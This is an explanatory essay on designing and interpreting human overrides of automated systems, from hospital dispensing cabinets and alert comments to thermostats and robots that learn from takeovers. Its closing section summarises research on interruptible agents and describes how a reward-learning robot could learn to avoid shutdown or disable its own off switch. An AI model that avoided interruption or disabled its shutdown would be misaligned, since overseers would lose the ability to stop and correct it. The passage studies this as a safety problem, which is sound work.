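For an airliner, the safe state is stable flight with someone in control. Disconnecting the autopilot takes one press because a pilot is there to take over. But as the 737 MAX's cutout switches showed, an easy override must also leave the pilot able to restore stable flight. A control that takes away the means to do so, such as engine shutdown, should be harder to use. When one engine is on fire, shutting down an engine protects the aircraft only if the pilot chooses the right one, so a deliberate sequence and a check by the second pilot are worth the few seconds they take.

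A ventilator breathes for a patient who cannot. Switching it off may be fatal within minutes, so "off" is a safeguard bypass. The protective override is to change to another way of ventilating the patient, for example by disconnecting the tube and squeezing a bag by hand, or by pressing a button that starts a simple fixed breathing rhythm. Staff should be able to do either at once. Turning the machine off while it is still connected to a patient can reasonably require a second action.

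Power grids are the hardest of the three. Disconnecting an overloaded line protects it but pushes its current onto other lines, which may then overload. Cutting off some customers can save the rest of the grid, but those customers may include people who depend on medical equipment at home. No single state is safe for everyone, and a delay can be as bad as a wrong action. Engineers can prepare limited actions in advance, such as briefly disconnecting a particular district, and make those quick to carry out, while requiring a second operator for anything larger. Where both errors can be disastrous, the threshold in the formula approaches 50%, so the operators' judgement matters a great deal. Better information about the likely effect of each action would then help more than any change to the button.

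In some systems, people disagree about who needs protection. Detaining a defendant may protect the public, but it harms a defendant who would have done nothing wrong if released. An investigation may protect a child or intrude on a blameless family. The Spanish police system that lets officers raise but not lower a woman's risk estimate reflects a decision that failing to protect her is the worse error. Designers cannot derive such a decision from the rule, so a legislature or another accountable body has to decide first how to weigh the harms.

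### The override on medicine cabinets

Some safeguards must be quick to bypass. One is the pharmacist's check on drugs from hospital medicine cabinets, which nurses can skip with an override. According to *Medication overrides pose much higher level of risk*, nurses can remove any drug on an override list for any patient, at any time, without a written order. When a patient's heart has stopped, waiting for the check is more dangerous than skipping it.

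Nurses also use the override when there is no emergency. AORN's *Limit Use of ADC Overrides to Keep Patients Safe* reports that the Institute for Safe Medication Practices found staff too often see it as a routine step. *Benefits and challenges associated with implementation and ongoing use of automated dispensing* (Jung, Walsh and colleagues, 2025) describes a study of one emergency department where about 27% of the overridden drugs had not needed the override. The pharmacist had approved those orders by the time the nurse gave the drug, so skipping the check had saved no time.

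The missing check can be fatal. Hospital Pharmacist's Letter's *Minimize Med Errors With Safe ADC Use* mentions a patient who died after a mix-up between Versed, a sedative, and vecuronium, which paralyses the muscles. In a later case, an agitated COVID-19 patient received verapamil, a heart drug, instead of Versed after a mistaken override. All three names begin with "Ve", so a nurse who types only those two letters may have to choose from a list that includes the wrong drug.

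Some hospitals therefore require nubrses to type five letters of the drug's name. Versed and verapamil share their first three letters but not their first five. The extra typing takes a moment longer, but like the retyping in the security experiments, it makes people attend to the detail that matters. ECRI's *Call to action* suggests displaying emergency drugs at the top of the screen, so that staff can find them without typing and the bypass stays quick in emergencies.

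Other restrictions concern which drugs are on the list. Jung and colleagues cite an article on a fatal error that recommends removing paralysing drugs from the cabinets, so that only trained staff can reach them. They also describe a hospital where the number of drugs on the list rose from 80 to 106 after pharmacists reviewed the override settings and policy, so a review does not always make overriding harder. They list no findings on how many errors were prevented by the restrictions they cover.

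Restrictions can also push people towards other shortcuts. The Pennsylvania Patient Safety Advisory describes staff who obtained drugs through the cabinet's "inventory" function, which is meant for counting stock. A hospital that restricted only the override might see its override rate fall while nurses went on skipping the pharmacist's check. The rate can also overstate how often staff override. American Nurse's *Successful implementation of a five-character override in automatic dispensing cabinets* found the most overrides in the recovery unit, the emergency department and the special procedures unit, but those units used cabinets with no link to patients' orders, where every removal looks like an override. Said, Joosub and colleagues note in *Analyzing override patterns in profiled automated dispensing cabinets* that no national standard sets an acceptable rate.

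### Slowing acceptance instead

Some researchers want to add friction for a different purpose, to stop people from accepting a machine's output too readily. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that people who supervise automated systems fall into quick, habitual approval, and that designers should interrupt the habit at important moments. The four methods they list are to have people record their own view before they see the machine's recommendation, let them choose whether and when to see it, ask them a question such as what evidence would change their mind, and block a consequential step until they have explicitly verified something.

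Adding a step before an operator can accept a proposal does not slow down an override. Suppose the chlorine plant's software proposes raising the set point from 0.5 to 0.8, and the operator must enter a reading from a second instrument before accepting. The set point stays at 0.5 while the operator gets the reading. The operator can still reject the proposal with one press, and the stop button works as quickly as before.

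Designers should decide how much to slow an action by whether it moves the plant towards or away from its safe state, whether the person or the machine proposed it. If the software detects an overdose and proposes stopping the plant, the operator should be able to agree with one press, because stopping moves the plant towards its safe state. Slowing every acceptance, regardless of what the machine has proposed, would delay that stop.

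Rejecting a proposal can also become too easy compared with approving it. A tired reviewer who must answer three questions to approve a proposal and none to reject it may reject sound proposals to save effort, and those rejections will look like independent judgement. This does little harm when waiting is safe, but when a patient needs a drug, rejecting it carelessly is as harmful as approving one carelessly.

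It is less certain that the friction improves decisions than that it does not make overriding harder. In the heart-sound experiment, physicians who had to judge first did no better than the others. Mitchell and colleagues accept that people may dislike systems that make them rely less on the machine. They recommend combining friction with other measures, such as breaks, regular practice without the machine, and changes to targets that reward fast approval.

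A controller that acts without waiting for agreement has no acceptance step to slow down, and neither does one with a veto window. A designer who wants people to think before accepting therefore has to use an approval gate, at least for the decisions where thinking matters.

### Misuse and sabotage

A prankster, a thief or an angry employee can also use an override that takes one press. Confirmation steps and forms are poor defences against them, because a saboteur will answer "Yes" to "Are you sure?" and can invent a reason. These steps also delay an honest operator in an emergency. Three other defences don't slow the override.

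The first way to make an override harder is to limit who can reach it. A stop button can be within reach of everyone who works beside the pump while the plant's locked door keeps others out. If operators can also stop the plant over a network, the system should check their identity when they log in, so that the stop itself remains a single action. Bypasses justify tighter limits than stops do. For medicine cabinets, Pharmacy Times' *Pharmacies should review automated dispensing cabinet practices* recommends keeping the products most at risk of theft as secure as possible and removing former employees' access.

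Making each use visible also helps. If pressing the stop sounds a horn and lights a lamp, colleagues come to see what happened, which deters pranks and brings help in a real emergency. A bypass needs a lasting signal. A disabled alarm is harder to hide or forget if it stays on every operator's screen until someone restores it than if it appears only in a settings menu.

Reviewing the records afterwards can then catch what the other measures miss. Jung and colleagues describe a children's intensive care unit where the cabinet's electronic records made discrepancies in controlled drugs, such as opioids, easier to notice than paper registers did. A single odd withdrawal may be a mistake, but the same person's withdrawals over several months may show theft. The review needs to cover more than overrides, since a thief can also use the inventory function.

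Sabotage by bypass calls for stronger protection than a malicious stop, because a bypass can stay hidden until the hazard arrives. Requiring a second person to agree before anyone disables the chlorine plant's automatic shutdown would stop a lone saboteur and would rarely delay anything urgent. The same requirement on the stop button would let an overdose continue if the second person were absent. A malicious stop is obvious, and the storage tank covers the gap if the plant can restart within the hour. Someone who presses the button every hour could still empty the tank, so a plant that suffers repeated false stops should remove that person's access and leave the button as it is.

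## What can a record of overrides reveal?

Override records can reveal faults in a controller as well as theft from a medicine cabinet. People who override a controller usually think it has made an error, so when many of them override the same command in the same circumstances, engineers have a reason to examine that command. Hospitals, warehouses and electricity companies have learned from such records, but they don't include errors that nobody corrected.

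### What to log without asking the operator

Software can record six things about an override while the operator keeps working. The table shows an invented entry for the chlorine plant, modelled on the false zero at Glassford.

| What to record | Example | Why engineers need it |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 02:14 | To match the override to a shift, a storm or a software update |
| State of the system | Instrument reads 0.7, controller receives 0.0, pump at 90% | To find where the reading went wrong |
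| Action the controller intended | Keep the pump at 90% | The override prevents this action, so it leaves no other trace |
| What the person did | Stopped the pump and closed the outlet | To tell a stop from a changed setting |
| What followed | Residual in the tank peaked at 2.1, then fell | To judge whether the override was right |
| Return of control | 09:40, after a technician corrected the scaling | To find overrides that nobody has ended |

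The second row needs both readings. If the log kept only the value the controller received, an engineer would see a pump running hard in response to a reading of no chlorine, which is how the controller should behave.

The log also has to include the commands that nobody overrode, because engineers can't calculate an override rate without them. It needs to include failed attempts too. A car that logged only successful engine shutdowns would have kept no record of the Camry driver's short presses on the power button.

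Engineers must also be able to tell a person's override from a technical failure. *Beyond Automation*, by Bourg, Godinez and colleagues, describes a test of 75 smart thermostats in 63 Californian homes. On days when electricity was expensive, the company running the test changed the thermostats' settings by a few degrees for some hours to reduce power use, which electricity companies call a demand response event. Residents could override the change at any time. For one of the two brands, the log categorized each thermostat that did not complete an event. Some customers had opted out partway through, while other thermostats had rejected the signal because they were in the wrong mode, or had not responded, generally because they had lost their Wi-Fi connection. A single count of thermostats that did not comply would have combined residents' overrides with technical failures. The categories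 were still imperfect, because "opted out" also covered changes made by other smart-home software.

### Broken rules and cranky comments

Partners HealthCare, a hospital group in Boston, had software that checked patients' records against a set of rules and displayed an alert when a rule's conditions were met. Clinicians who overrode an alert could type a comment. The group collected these comments for audits, and a student reviewing them noticed that some sounded angry. *Cranky comments* (Aaron, McEvoy and colleagues, 2018) then examined the comments systematically.

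Between May 2015 and March 2017, 282 rules produced alerts, and 120 of them had at least 10 comments. For each of the 120, one reviewer checked up to 50 comments against the patients' records and the rule's logic, and a second reviewer checked the conclusion. They classed 62 rules as broken. A rule counted as broken if even one alert had appeared contrary to its stated logic, so some of these faults may have been rare. Another 13 rules failed to account for something important in a patient's chart. These 75 rules were 27% of the 282, but nobody examined the 162 rules with fewer than 10 comments, so the number of faulty rules may be higher.

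The comments often pointed to the cause. One alert was meant to appear when a patient on the heart drug digoxin had a potassium level below 3.0 or no recent potassium test. A clinician wrote, "Inappropriate warning as K is 4.3". The alert misfired when the laboratory had stored a word such as "hemolyzed" (meaning a spoiled sample) instead of a number. After the fix, it appeared 474 times a week, down from 977. Comments on another alert included "On carvedilol!!!!!!!" and "you are stupid". That alert recommended a beta blocker to patients who were already taking one, carvedilol, because the drug database listed carvedilol in a different class.

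Aaron and colleagues also tested shortcuts for finding the faulty rules. Since 75 of the 120 rules had a fault, 20 rules picked at random would include 12 or 13 faulty ones. The 20 rules with the most comments per alert included only 8. Ranking rules by the share of comments with words or punctuation that suggested annoyance put 16 faulty rules in the top 20. A statistical classifier, which took much more work to prepare, found 17. The content of the comments was therefore a better guide than their frequency. The hospital group decided to email all new comments daily to the team that maintains the alerts, with the annoyed ones highlighted.

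*Real-Time User Feedback to Support Clinical Decision Support System Improvement* (Rubins, McCoy and colleagues, 2022) describes this daily review at the same group, by then called Mass General Brigham, and at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville. Clinicians at the two organizations commented on fewer than 2% of alerts, but still left 623,270 override comments. One clinician's comment that a patient awaiting heart surgery had "already received beta blocker" led the team to discover that this alert's list of beta blockers also lacked carvedilol. Adding it cut the alert's frequency by 97%. When engineers find a fault in one rule, they should look for the same fault in the others.

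Many comments have nothing to do with faults. In a sample of 200 comments from the two hospital groups, 22% gave a sound reason for an exception, such as a patient about to go home, and 19% concerned alerts that had fired inappropriately. Someone therefore has to check each promising comment against the patient's chart. The method also depends on clinicians writing something meaningful, and Alsaidan and colleagues found that most of the free text in Riyadh was nonsense.

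### Counting overrides and summarising reasons

Someone has to read the comments, so some hospitals start with override counts. Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts*, studied about 1,500 alerts that interrupted staff at the Mayo Clinic from January to June 2023. They ranked the alerts by number of overrides, plotted each one's trend, and sorted the overrides by hospital, job and department. A panel of more than 30 clinicians and technical staff then discussed why people were overriding the top alerts. The panel did not recognise one of these alerts, so the researchers interviewed the people involved.

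Eleven alerts accounted for nearly half of all overrides. Staff overrode these about 95% of the time, compared with 75% for the rest. Eight of the 11 had a steady override rate, which the panel could often explain. For example, one alert told physicians to verify a patient's home medicines, but it also appeared when a physician opened the list before the pharmacist had finished with it. Four of the eight existed to satisfy regulations, so they may have worked as their designers intended and still been a nuisance.

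The alert that the panel did not recognise warned that a patient with an infection lacked the right isolation precautions. Overrides of it rose sharply in April 2023, mostly at one site. Technical staff found no error in its logic and no recent change to it, but the hospital had changed its policy and no longer required everyone to wear masks against COVID-19. Nurses at the site also thought that checking isolation was not their job. The team recommended showing the alert only to infection-control staff, without interrupting them.

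Ranking alerts by the number of overrides finds those that waste the most time, but it can miss a rule that seldom fires and is always wrong. Monitoring for sudden changes misses a rule that has been broken from the start, because that rule shows no change. Comments can expose both kinds of fault when someone reads them.

A language model can help summarize the comments clinicians write when they override alerts. Vanderbilt's clinicians wrote 85,886 comments in one year. In *Why do users override alerts?*, Liu, McCoy and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, 3,919 comments on 8 alerts. They had it group the reasons for overriding each alert and list example comments for each group. Two physicians also summarized the same comments. Five experts then rated all the summaries from 1 to 5 without knowing who or what had written them.

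| Average rating | GPT-4 | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 4.2 | 4.1 |
| Complete | 3.4 | 2.7 |
| Accurate | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Useful for improving the alert | 4.0 | 3.9 |

Only the difference in completeness was statistically significant. The experts found no invented reasons in GPT-4's summaries. But a completeness score of 3.4 is only slightly above neutral, and the omissions could matter, because a summary of common reasons might leave out the one clinician's mention of a beta blocker. Liu and colleagues did not test whether the summaries helped anyone find a broken rule. Today's models are much stronger than GPT-4, and a hospital could use one to check each comment against the patient's chart, as Aaron and colleagues' reviewers did by hand.

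### Predicting what packers will do

In the warehouses of the Chinese online retailer Alibaba, software tells packers which box to use for an order and in what sequence to pack the items, so as to waste as little space as possible. *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) found that packers departed from these instructions for 5.8% of packages, and that this slowed packing.

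Sun and colleagues distinguish two reasons why packers depart from the software's instructions. Sometimes they know something the software doesn't and have a better solution. At other times they find the instructions too complicated to follow exactly, or would rather not follow them. Better data would help the software in the first case, while the second calls for instructions that are easier to carry out.

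The researchers used machine learning to predict which packages workers were likely to move to a larger box, and changed the software's instructions for those packages in advance. They then randomly assigned orders to the old or the new software. Among the packages the model had flagged, workers switched to a larger box for 23.8% under the new software and 29.5% under the old. Average packing time for these packages fell by 4.5%.

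The time saved is better evidence than the lower rate of switching. Software that always prescribed the largest box would reduce that rate to zero, but it would waste cardboard and space in delivery vans. A model that predicts overrides learns what people will do, which may differ from what they should do. A controller trained on the record can likewise learn their bad habits.

### Thermostats

Thermostats provide much larger records of ordinary people overriding a machine. Sarran, Gunay and colleagues (2021), in *A data-driven study of thermostat overrides during demand response events*, analysed 6,389 North American thermostats in the summer of 2019. Residents overrode 12.9% of the events, and overrides reduced the expected power savings by about the same share. The best predictors included how often people normally changed their thermostat, the outdoor temperature and the length of the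 event.

Another analysis of data from the same thermostat maker's customers, *Exploring thermostat override behavior during direct load control events*, put the rate at 35%. The two analyses may have covered different homes and events, or defined an override differently, so a rate is hard to interpret without its definition.

The definition can also exclude people who object in advance. Utilities often announce an event a day ahead. Tomat, Vellei and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding patterns of thermostat overrides after demand response events*, found that some people changed the temperature setting before the event began, to soften its effect. The thermostat returned to their chosen setting when the event ended. These people never interrupted an event, so anyone counting only overrides during events would assume they were content. The researchers could see the earlier change because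 the thermostats saved their settings every five minutes.

A record can also show that the controller is annoying people. In one of Bourg and colleagues' tests, the thermostats received a new setting every hour to follow the electricity price, and residents got up to seven notifications in a single period. Rejections were the highest of any test, and no thermostat completed all its signals on any test day. The researchers also tried cooling homes before an event, which utilities believe makes the event more comfortable. Opt-outs were slightly higher on days with pre-cooling than on days without it, and residents told interviewers they felt the temperature more after the cool spell. With so few homes, these results are only suggestive.

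Sacramento's electricity company used each home's record to decide how long to control it, as Liddell, Austin and Chakraborty explain in *Smart Thermostat DR Gets a Makeover*. If a home had saved power for only the first two hours of earlier three-hour events, the company controlled it for two hours. It staggered the start times, hoping to keep the total saving constant throughout the event. On the one day in 2025 when the company chose the groups this way, the saving was steadier but smaller, averaging 0.61 kilowatts per home against 0.80 in homes it controlled as usual. In the lowest hour, the saving was 0.50 kilowatts per home in both cases. The comparison homes may have differed from the others, so one day's result does not settle whether the idea works.

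### How to read an override rate

A total override rate averages over people and rules that may have little in common. Suppose four operators at the chlorine plant each handle 100 commands from each of three rules. One rule adjusts the dose to the flow, the second lowers it at night, and the third raises it in storms. The table shows how many commands each operator overrode.

| Operator | Flow rule | Night rule | Storm rule | All rules |
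|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 20 | 24 of 300 (8%) |
| B | 2 | 2 | 20 | 24 of 300 (8%) |
| C | 2 | 2 | 20 | 24 of 300 (8%) |
| D | 14 | 14 | 20 | 48 of 300 (16%) |
| All operators | 20 of 400 (5%) | 20 of 400 (5%) | 80 of 400 (20%) | 120 of 1,200 (10%) |

The overall override rate of 10% doesn't describe either the rules or the operators well. All four operators override the storm rule 20% of the time, so the problem is probably the rule. Before changing the rule, engineers can run the new version on the logged storms to see what it would have done. Herrmann suggests a similar check for pump failure warnings, where the operator tests a higher threshold on past cases in which the warning was correct.

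Operator D overrides the other two rules seven times as often as the other operators do. D may be overcautious or badly trained, or may be the only one who notices a real problem. Perhaps D works mostly at night, when an instrument drifts. Comparing shifts would test this, and the entries on what happened afterwards would show whether D's overrides were right. A minority of people can do better than an algorithm while most do worse, as Angelova and colleagues found in their study of bail judges. An override can also be an experiment. Herrmann describes a plant operator who has a spare pump ready and ignores a warning to see whether the old pump will last.

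Breaking down overrides by situation can explain a rate that seems to be due to a particular person or rule. A small community hospital complained to Rubins and colleagues about an alert that asked clinicians to restore a patient's "primary team". The alert appeared for every patient there because the hospital did not assign such teams. Rubins and colleagues turned it off at that hospital and left it on elsewhere. *Factors Affecting Override Behavior during Demand Flexibility from High-Resolution Smart Thermostat Data*, which covers about 5,000 US households, links overrides to the temperature, the type of housing and the household's earlier overrides.

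The more ways an engineer splits a record of overrides, the more groups will have unusual rates by chance. If people override 10% of commands on average, a sound rule that issues 20 commands has about a 13% chance of being overridden at least four times, a rate of 20% or more. Among 20 such rules, two or three would look faulty. A high rate in a small group is a reason to look at the individual cases.

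An override rate also doesn't measure how much the overrides matter. *Quantifying the Impact of Override Behavior on a Summer Demand Response Program* estimates that overrides in a Californian programme with 403 thermostats halved the savings in cooling power but reduced the programme's value for grid reliability by only 10%.

### What a low rate can mean

A log with few overrides looks the same whether the controller rarely makes errors, people don't notice its errors, or they find overriding too burdensome.

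Suppose that the chlorine controller makes 100 errors in a year and that the operators notice every one. Seventy are small, with an expected harm of 6 units each, and 30 are large, with an expected harm of 20 each. As before, operators act only when the expected harm exceeds 12, which is 4 for stopping the plant plus 8 for the form and the blame they personally face. The first row of the table shows the result, and the other rows change one thing at a time.

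| Situation | Harm of each of the 70 small errors | Harm of each of the 30 large errors | Harm needed before the operator acts | Overrides in the log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Form and blame | 6 | 20 | More than 12 | 30 |
| No form or blame | 6 | 20 | More than 4 | 100 |
| Form and blame, with the large errors halved | 6 | 10 | More than 12 | 0 |
| Form and blame, with override counts affecting pay | 6 | 20 | More than 22 | 0 |

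In the first row, the log contains 30 overrides, all of large errors. An engineer who trusted it would conclude that the controller makes only a few errors, all of them large, although most of its errors are small. The 70 errors missing from the log do 420 units of harm. If the plant abolished the form and the blame, overrides would more than triple, and a manager might think that the controller had become worse. If engineers instead halved the size of the large errors, the log would be empty, but the controller would still make 100 errors a year.

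Thermostat data suggest that people respond sooner to large problems. Kane and Sharma's *Data-driven Identification of Occupant Thermostat-Behavior Dynamics* uses data from 27,764 thermostats to estimate how long people take to override a change of setting. On average, people who moved the setting by 8 degrees Fahrenheit did so after about 15 minutes, and those who moved it by 2 degrees took about 30. If a change lasted only 20 minutes, the record of overrides would therefore show mainly the strongest objections.

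Organisations can also lower the override rate by removing the people who override. Bourg and colleagues report that utilities drop customers who often opt out of events, which may partly explain why utilities' own evaluations report larger savings. One of the two thermostat brands let programme operators block overrides entirely, which would bring the rate to zero without showing whether customers were comfortable.

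Some faults leave no override to record because the system fails to act. If a drug alert doesn't appear when it should, for example, the doctor sees an ordinary screen. Wright, Hickman and colleagues (2016), in *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions*, found that such failures are particularly difficult to detect and that malfunctions in general often last a long time. The causes of the malfunctions included software upgrades, changed codes and rules that someone had disabled by accident. To find silent failures, engineers have to test the system with cases in which it should act.

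The best way to find errors that people saw and let pass is to check a random sample of the commands that nobody overrode. If the 100 errors occurred among 10,000 commands and operators overrode 30, a reviewer who examined 500 of the other 9,970 would expect to find three or four of the 70 missing errors. Scaling that up gives roughly the right total, but the reviewer could easily find one or seven by chance, which would suggest about 20 or 140 missing errors. A larger sample would narrow the range. The sample would not show why people let the errors pass. Inserting known errors, as Neely proposes, tests whether people notice them. If they do notice and still do not override, the burden of overriding is the likelier explanation.

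### Why rating staff spoils the record

Managers may want to use a log with names in it to compare employees, but doing so discourages overrides. In the last row of the table, the plant counts each operator's overrides when setting pay, which raises the personal cost of an override from 8 to 18. The operator then waits until the expected harm exceeds 22, so even the 30 large errors disappear from the log. The manager sees no disagreement between operators and controller, and the engineers lose the evidence they need to fix the controller.

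Rewarding overrides would distort the record in the other direction. If managers suspected that operators who rarely overrode the system were inattentive, those operators could protect themselves by making small, harmless changes, as the food manufacturer's planners seemed to do with their forecasts. An engineer could no longer tell those changes from real objections.

Pressure on the employee who overrides unusually often may do the most damage. Suppose operator D had been right about the instrument at night, and a manager told D to override as seldom as A, B and C. The override rate would fall from 10% to 8%, but the plant would have silenced the only person reporting the fault, and the instrument would go on drifting.

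The plant still needs names in the log, because investigators may have to trace theft or sabotage and engineers may want to ask an operator what happened. It can keep the names out of appraisals and let only those two groups look them up. Follow-up from engineers can also encourage people to report more. Rubins and colleagues' teams tried to reply to everyone who left feedback through a link in an alert, explaining what they had found and what they planned to do. They report that staff appreciated knowing someone had read their feedback.

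## What happens when a system learns from being overridden?

Engineers can read a record of overrides and decide what to change. Some controllers instead adjust their own behaviour after each override. Robots that learn this way have improved quickly in recent experiments. But a system can learn from an override either to do the task better or to avoid being overridden, and learning to avoid overrides can make them useless.

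### How a takeover becomes training data

A robot's policy is the rule it uses to choose its next action. The simplest way to teach a policy is to record a person doing the task and train software to copy the person's actions. A robot trained this way makes small errors that lead it into situations the person never demonstrated, where it makes larger ones.

DAgger, a training method, lets a robot act and asks an expert, who is not fully in control, which action would have been right in each situation the robot reaches. In *HG-DAgger*, Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) argue that this lack of full control reduces safety and probably makes the expert's answers worse, because the machine seems to respond late to commands. In their variant, the expert watches the robot, takes full control when it is heading for trouble, and then hands control back. The expert's actions are added to the training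 data. This variant outperformed both DAgger and simply copying the expert in simulated and real driving.

Suppose a learning controller runs the chlorine plant. When the river turns muddy, the controller keeps the set point at 0.5 and the operator raises it to 0.8. The controller records the water conditions with the operator's choice, and after its next update it uses a set point closer to 0.8 in similar water.

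A takeover also gives information about what the machine did beforehand. In *Learning from Interventions* (2020), Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues distinguish explicit feedback, which is the person's own action, from implicit feedback, which comes from the timing of the takeover. The person presumably disliked what the robot was doing just before the takeover and tolerated what it was doing earlier, so software can mark the last moments before a takeover as bad.

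Someone has to decide how many actions before a takeover to mark. Suppose a robot chooses ten actions a second and the software marks the last ten. If the person takes over 2.7 seconds after a mistake, about the average delay in the driving simulators, the software misses the mistake and may instead mark the robot's attempts to recover. Marking enough actions to include the mistake also marks sound actions that came before it.

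Copying corrections teaches the robot little beyond what the person can do. In reinforcement learning, the robot tries its own actions and learns to estimate how good each one is from a reward, a number that measures success. Systems such as HiL-SERL combine both methods, so a person's takeovers steer the robot away from failures and the rewards let it improve on the person's technique.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

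*Recova* (2026) trained robots on tasks such as stacking rings, packing a pencil box and drawing mahjong tiles. Training on the operators' demonstrations and takeovers raised the policy's average success rate from 23.8% to 77.5%. Automatic recovery skills raised it to 87.5%. They helped most with the rings and the pencil box, adding 15 percentage points to each, because one misplaced piece in those tasks blocks all the remaining steps.

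On one mahjong task, *Recova* also tracked takeovers over four rounds of training. In the first round, operators took over in seven of eight episodes, and the policy completed the other one. In the fourth round, they took over in none of the seven episodes, and the policy completed six. The change is too large to be chance alone, even with so few episodes per round. In a later 14-minute session with four robot stations running at once, the policy completed 22 of 31 episodes, and people were in control for 11% of the stations' combined time.

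Other researchers have handed part of the supervision to software. *UniIntervene* (2026) compared HiL-SERL with a software agent that intervenes on its own, using five tasks on a real robot arm. With the agent, average success was 8.6% higher and human interventions fell by 57%. This saves people time, but it does not show that the policy needed less correction, since the software was doing some of the correcting. A successor, *UniIntervene++* (2026), trains the intervening agent together with the policy and keeps the human override outside both as a separate safety layer.

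These experiments usually report an intervention rate, often the share of robot steps under human control. *How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?* (2026) computes it over the latest five episodes to reduce noise. Like any override rate, an intervention rate can fall without the robot improving, so it means little without a success rate.

Corrections vary in quality. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people familiar with operating robots used remote control to supervise a simulated robot arm while it learned three tasks. They tended to step in when its progress stalled, but their action helped the task more than the robot's in only 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections. *Q-OIL* therefore treats people's actions as soft guidance. People may correct better when they handle the equipment directly, because a simulated arm is awkward to steer remotely.

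Researchers deal with poor corrections in different ways. *Human-in-the-loop Online Rejection Sampling for Robotic Manipulation* (2025) keeps an episode with a takeover only if it ends in success. This removes bad corrections but also discards good ones that came too late to save the episode. *ROVE* (2026), on humanoid robots, treats takeovers as a mixture of good and bad data. It cites work on robot hands showing that a mismatch between the person's pose and the robot's at the moment of takeover can make the hand jump and leave it performing worse.

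### What silence means

Software that marks unchallenged actions as acceptable relies on the assumption that people override what they dislike. The more often people override errors, the safer this assumption is.

Suppose that 100 of a controller's 1,000 commands are wrong, and that operators override 60% of the wrong ones and 2% of the right ones. Of the 922 commands that they don't override, 40 are wrong. That is 4.3%, compared with 10% of all commands, so the absence of an override is useful evidence that a command was right. Now suppose that operators have to fill in a form, or are working a long shift, and override only 10% of the wrong commands and still 2% of the right ones. Of the 972 commands that they don't override, 90 are wrong, or 9.3%. The absence of an override is now almost worthless as evidence, although the controller and its task haven't changed.

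A learner that counts every unchallenged command as a good example would train on those 90 errors and become more likely to repeat them. An override is much stronger evidence, since 60 of the 78 commands that operators overrode in the first case were wrong. A cautious designer therefore gives an unchallenged command far less weight than a corrected one, and sets that weight by checking unchallenged commands against their results.

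### Estimating whether the person will step in

A robot can also use past overrides to predict the operator's behaviour. Banik and Hovakimyan (2026), in *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams*, define override propensity as the likelihood that a person will take control when the robot has not asked them to. Their method estimates it with a running average:

new estimate = λ × old estimate + (1 − λ) × (1 if the person overrode at this step, 0 if not).

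λ lies between 0 and 1, and a larger λ makes the estimate change more slowly. With λ at 0.9, an estimate of 0.70 falls to 0.63 after a step without an override and rises to 0.73 after a step with one.

The robot compares the estimate with two thresholds. Above the upper one, it can expect the person to override when needed. Between the two, whether it can expect this depends on the situation. Below the lower one, it should not count on the person and should consider alerting them. The thresholds depend on *h*, the cost to the person of taking over, such as the effort of shifting attention, and *a*, the cost to the robot of asking. If these costs are the same in every situation, the two thresholds coincide at *h* / (*h* + *a*). In Banik and Hovakimyan's example, *h* is 0.3 and *a* is 0.2, so the threshold is 0.6.

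The estimate also affects when the robot should ask for a handover. Suppose leaving the robot in control would cost *D* more than putting the person in control. In the model, carrying on then costs *D*, and asking for a handover costs *h* + *a*, which is 0.5. Waiting for the person to step in costs *h* + (1 − *p*) × *D*, where *p* is the override propensity. The table shows which choice has the lowest cost.

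| Extra cost of leaving the robot in control | Operator likely to override (*p* = 0.7) | Operator unlikely to override (*p* = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | Carry on | Carry on |
| 0.6 | Leave it to the operator to step in | Ask for a handover |
| 0.8 | Ask for a handover | Ask for a handover |

With an attentive operator, the robot can leave medium-sized problems to the operator's judgement. With an inattentive one, it has to ask.

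Banik and Hovakimyan tested the switching rule on a simulated drone that had to descend to a set height. The rule's average cost was 40.5, compared with 43.2 when the person was always in control and 45.6 when the robot was. A simpler rule that called in the person whenever the drone was too far from its target did worst, at 55.3. The operator was also simulated, with propensities that the software knew in advance, so this result does not test the running average.

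A more basic weakness of the running average is that every step without an override lowers the estimate, even when nothing was wrong. With λ at 0.9, two such steps take an estimate of 0.70 below the 0.6 threshold, and a step in the drone simulation lasts a tenth of a second, so an operator closely watching a faultless robot would look inattentive. Banik and Hovakimyan suggest letting the estimate vary with the situation, but leave that to later work. An estimate based only on moments when an override was warranted would be more useful, but it would require another way to identify those moments.

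A hard-to-use control lowers the estimate for a different reason. If stopping the chlorine pump requires a form, the operator stops it less often, and the software estimates a low propensity. A designer might read that as trust in the controller and allow it more freedom. The robot might send more alerts to someone who is already alert and still has to fill in the form. The form also raises *h*, and if *h* goes from 0.3 to 0.8, the threshold rises from 0.6 to 0.8 just as the estimate falls. When the estimate is low, Banik and Hovakimyan recommend either alerting the person or making it easier to switch, and only the second would help here. Software can tell the two causes apart only if it also records failed attempts, such as a stop that someone began and abandoned at the form.

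### How a learner comes to avoid interruption

When a robot learns from rewards, an override can reduce the reward it receives. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a warehouse robot that can sort boxes indoors for a reward of 0.6 or fetch boxes from outside, which its owners prefer, for a reward of 1. But it rains half the time, and then someone has to shut the robot down and carry it inside, and it gets no reward. This lowers the average reward for going outside to 0.5, so the robot learns to stay inside, though nobody intended the shutdowns to teach it that. A robot that could reach its own off switch might likewise learn to disable it to avoid losing reward.

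Orseau and Armstrong call an agent safely interruptible if, however often it is interrupted, it eventually learns to act as if nobody would ever interrupt it again. They first treat an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's own behaviour instead of an event in its surroundings. When a person presses the button, the agent follows a substitute policy, such as "stop moving", as if it had chosen to. The agent must also sometimes escape interruption early in training, because otherwise it could never learn what the interrupted actions lead to. The probability that a press takes effect therefore starts below one and rises towards it.

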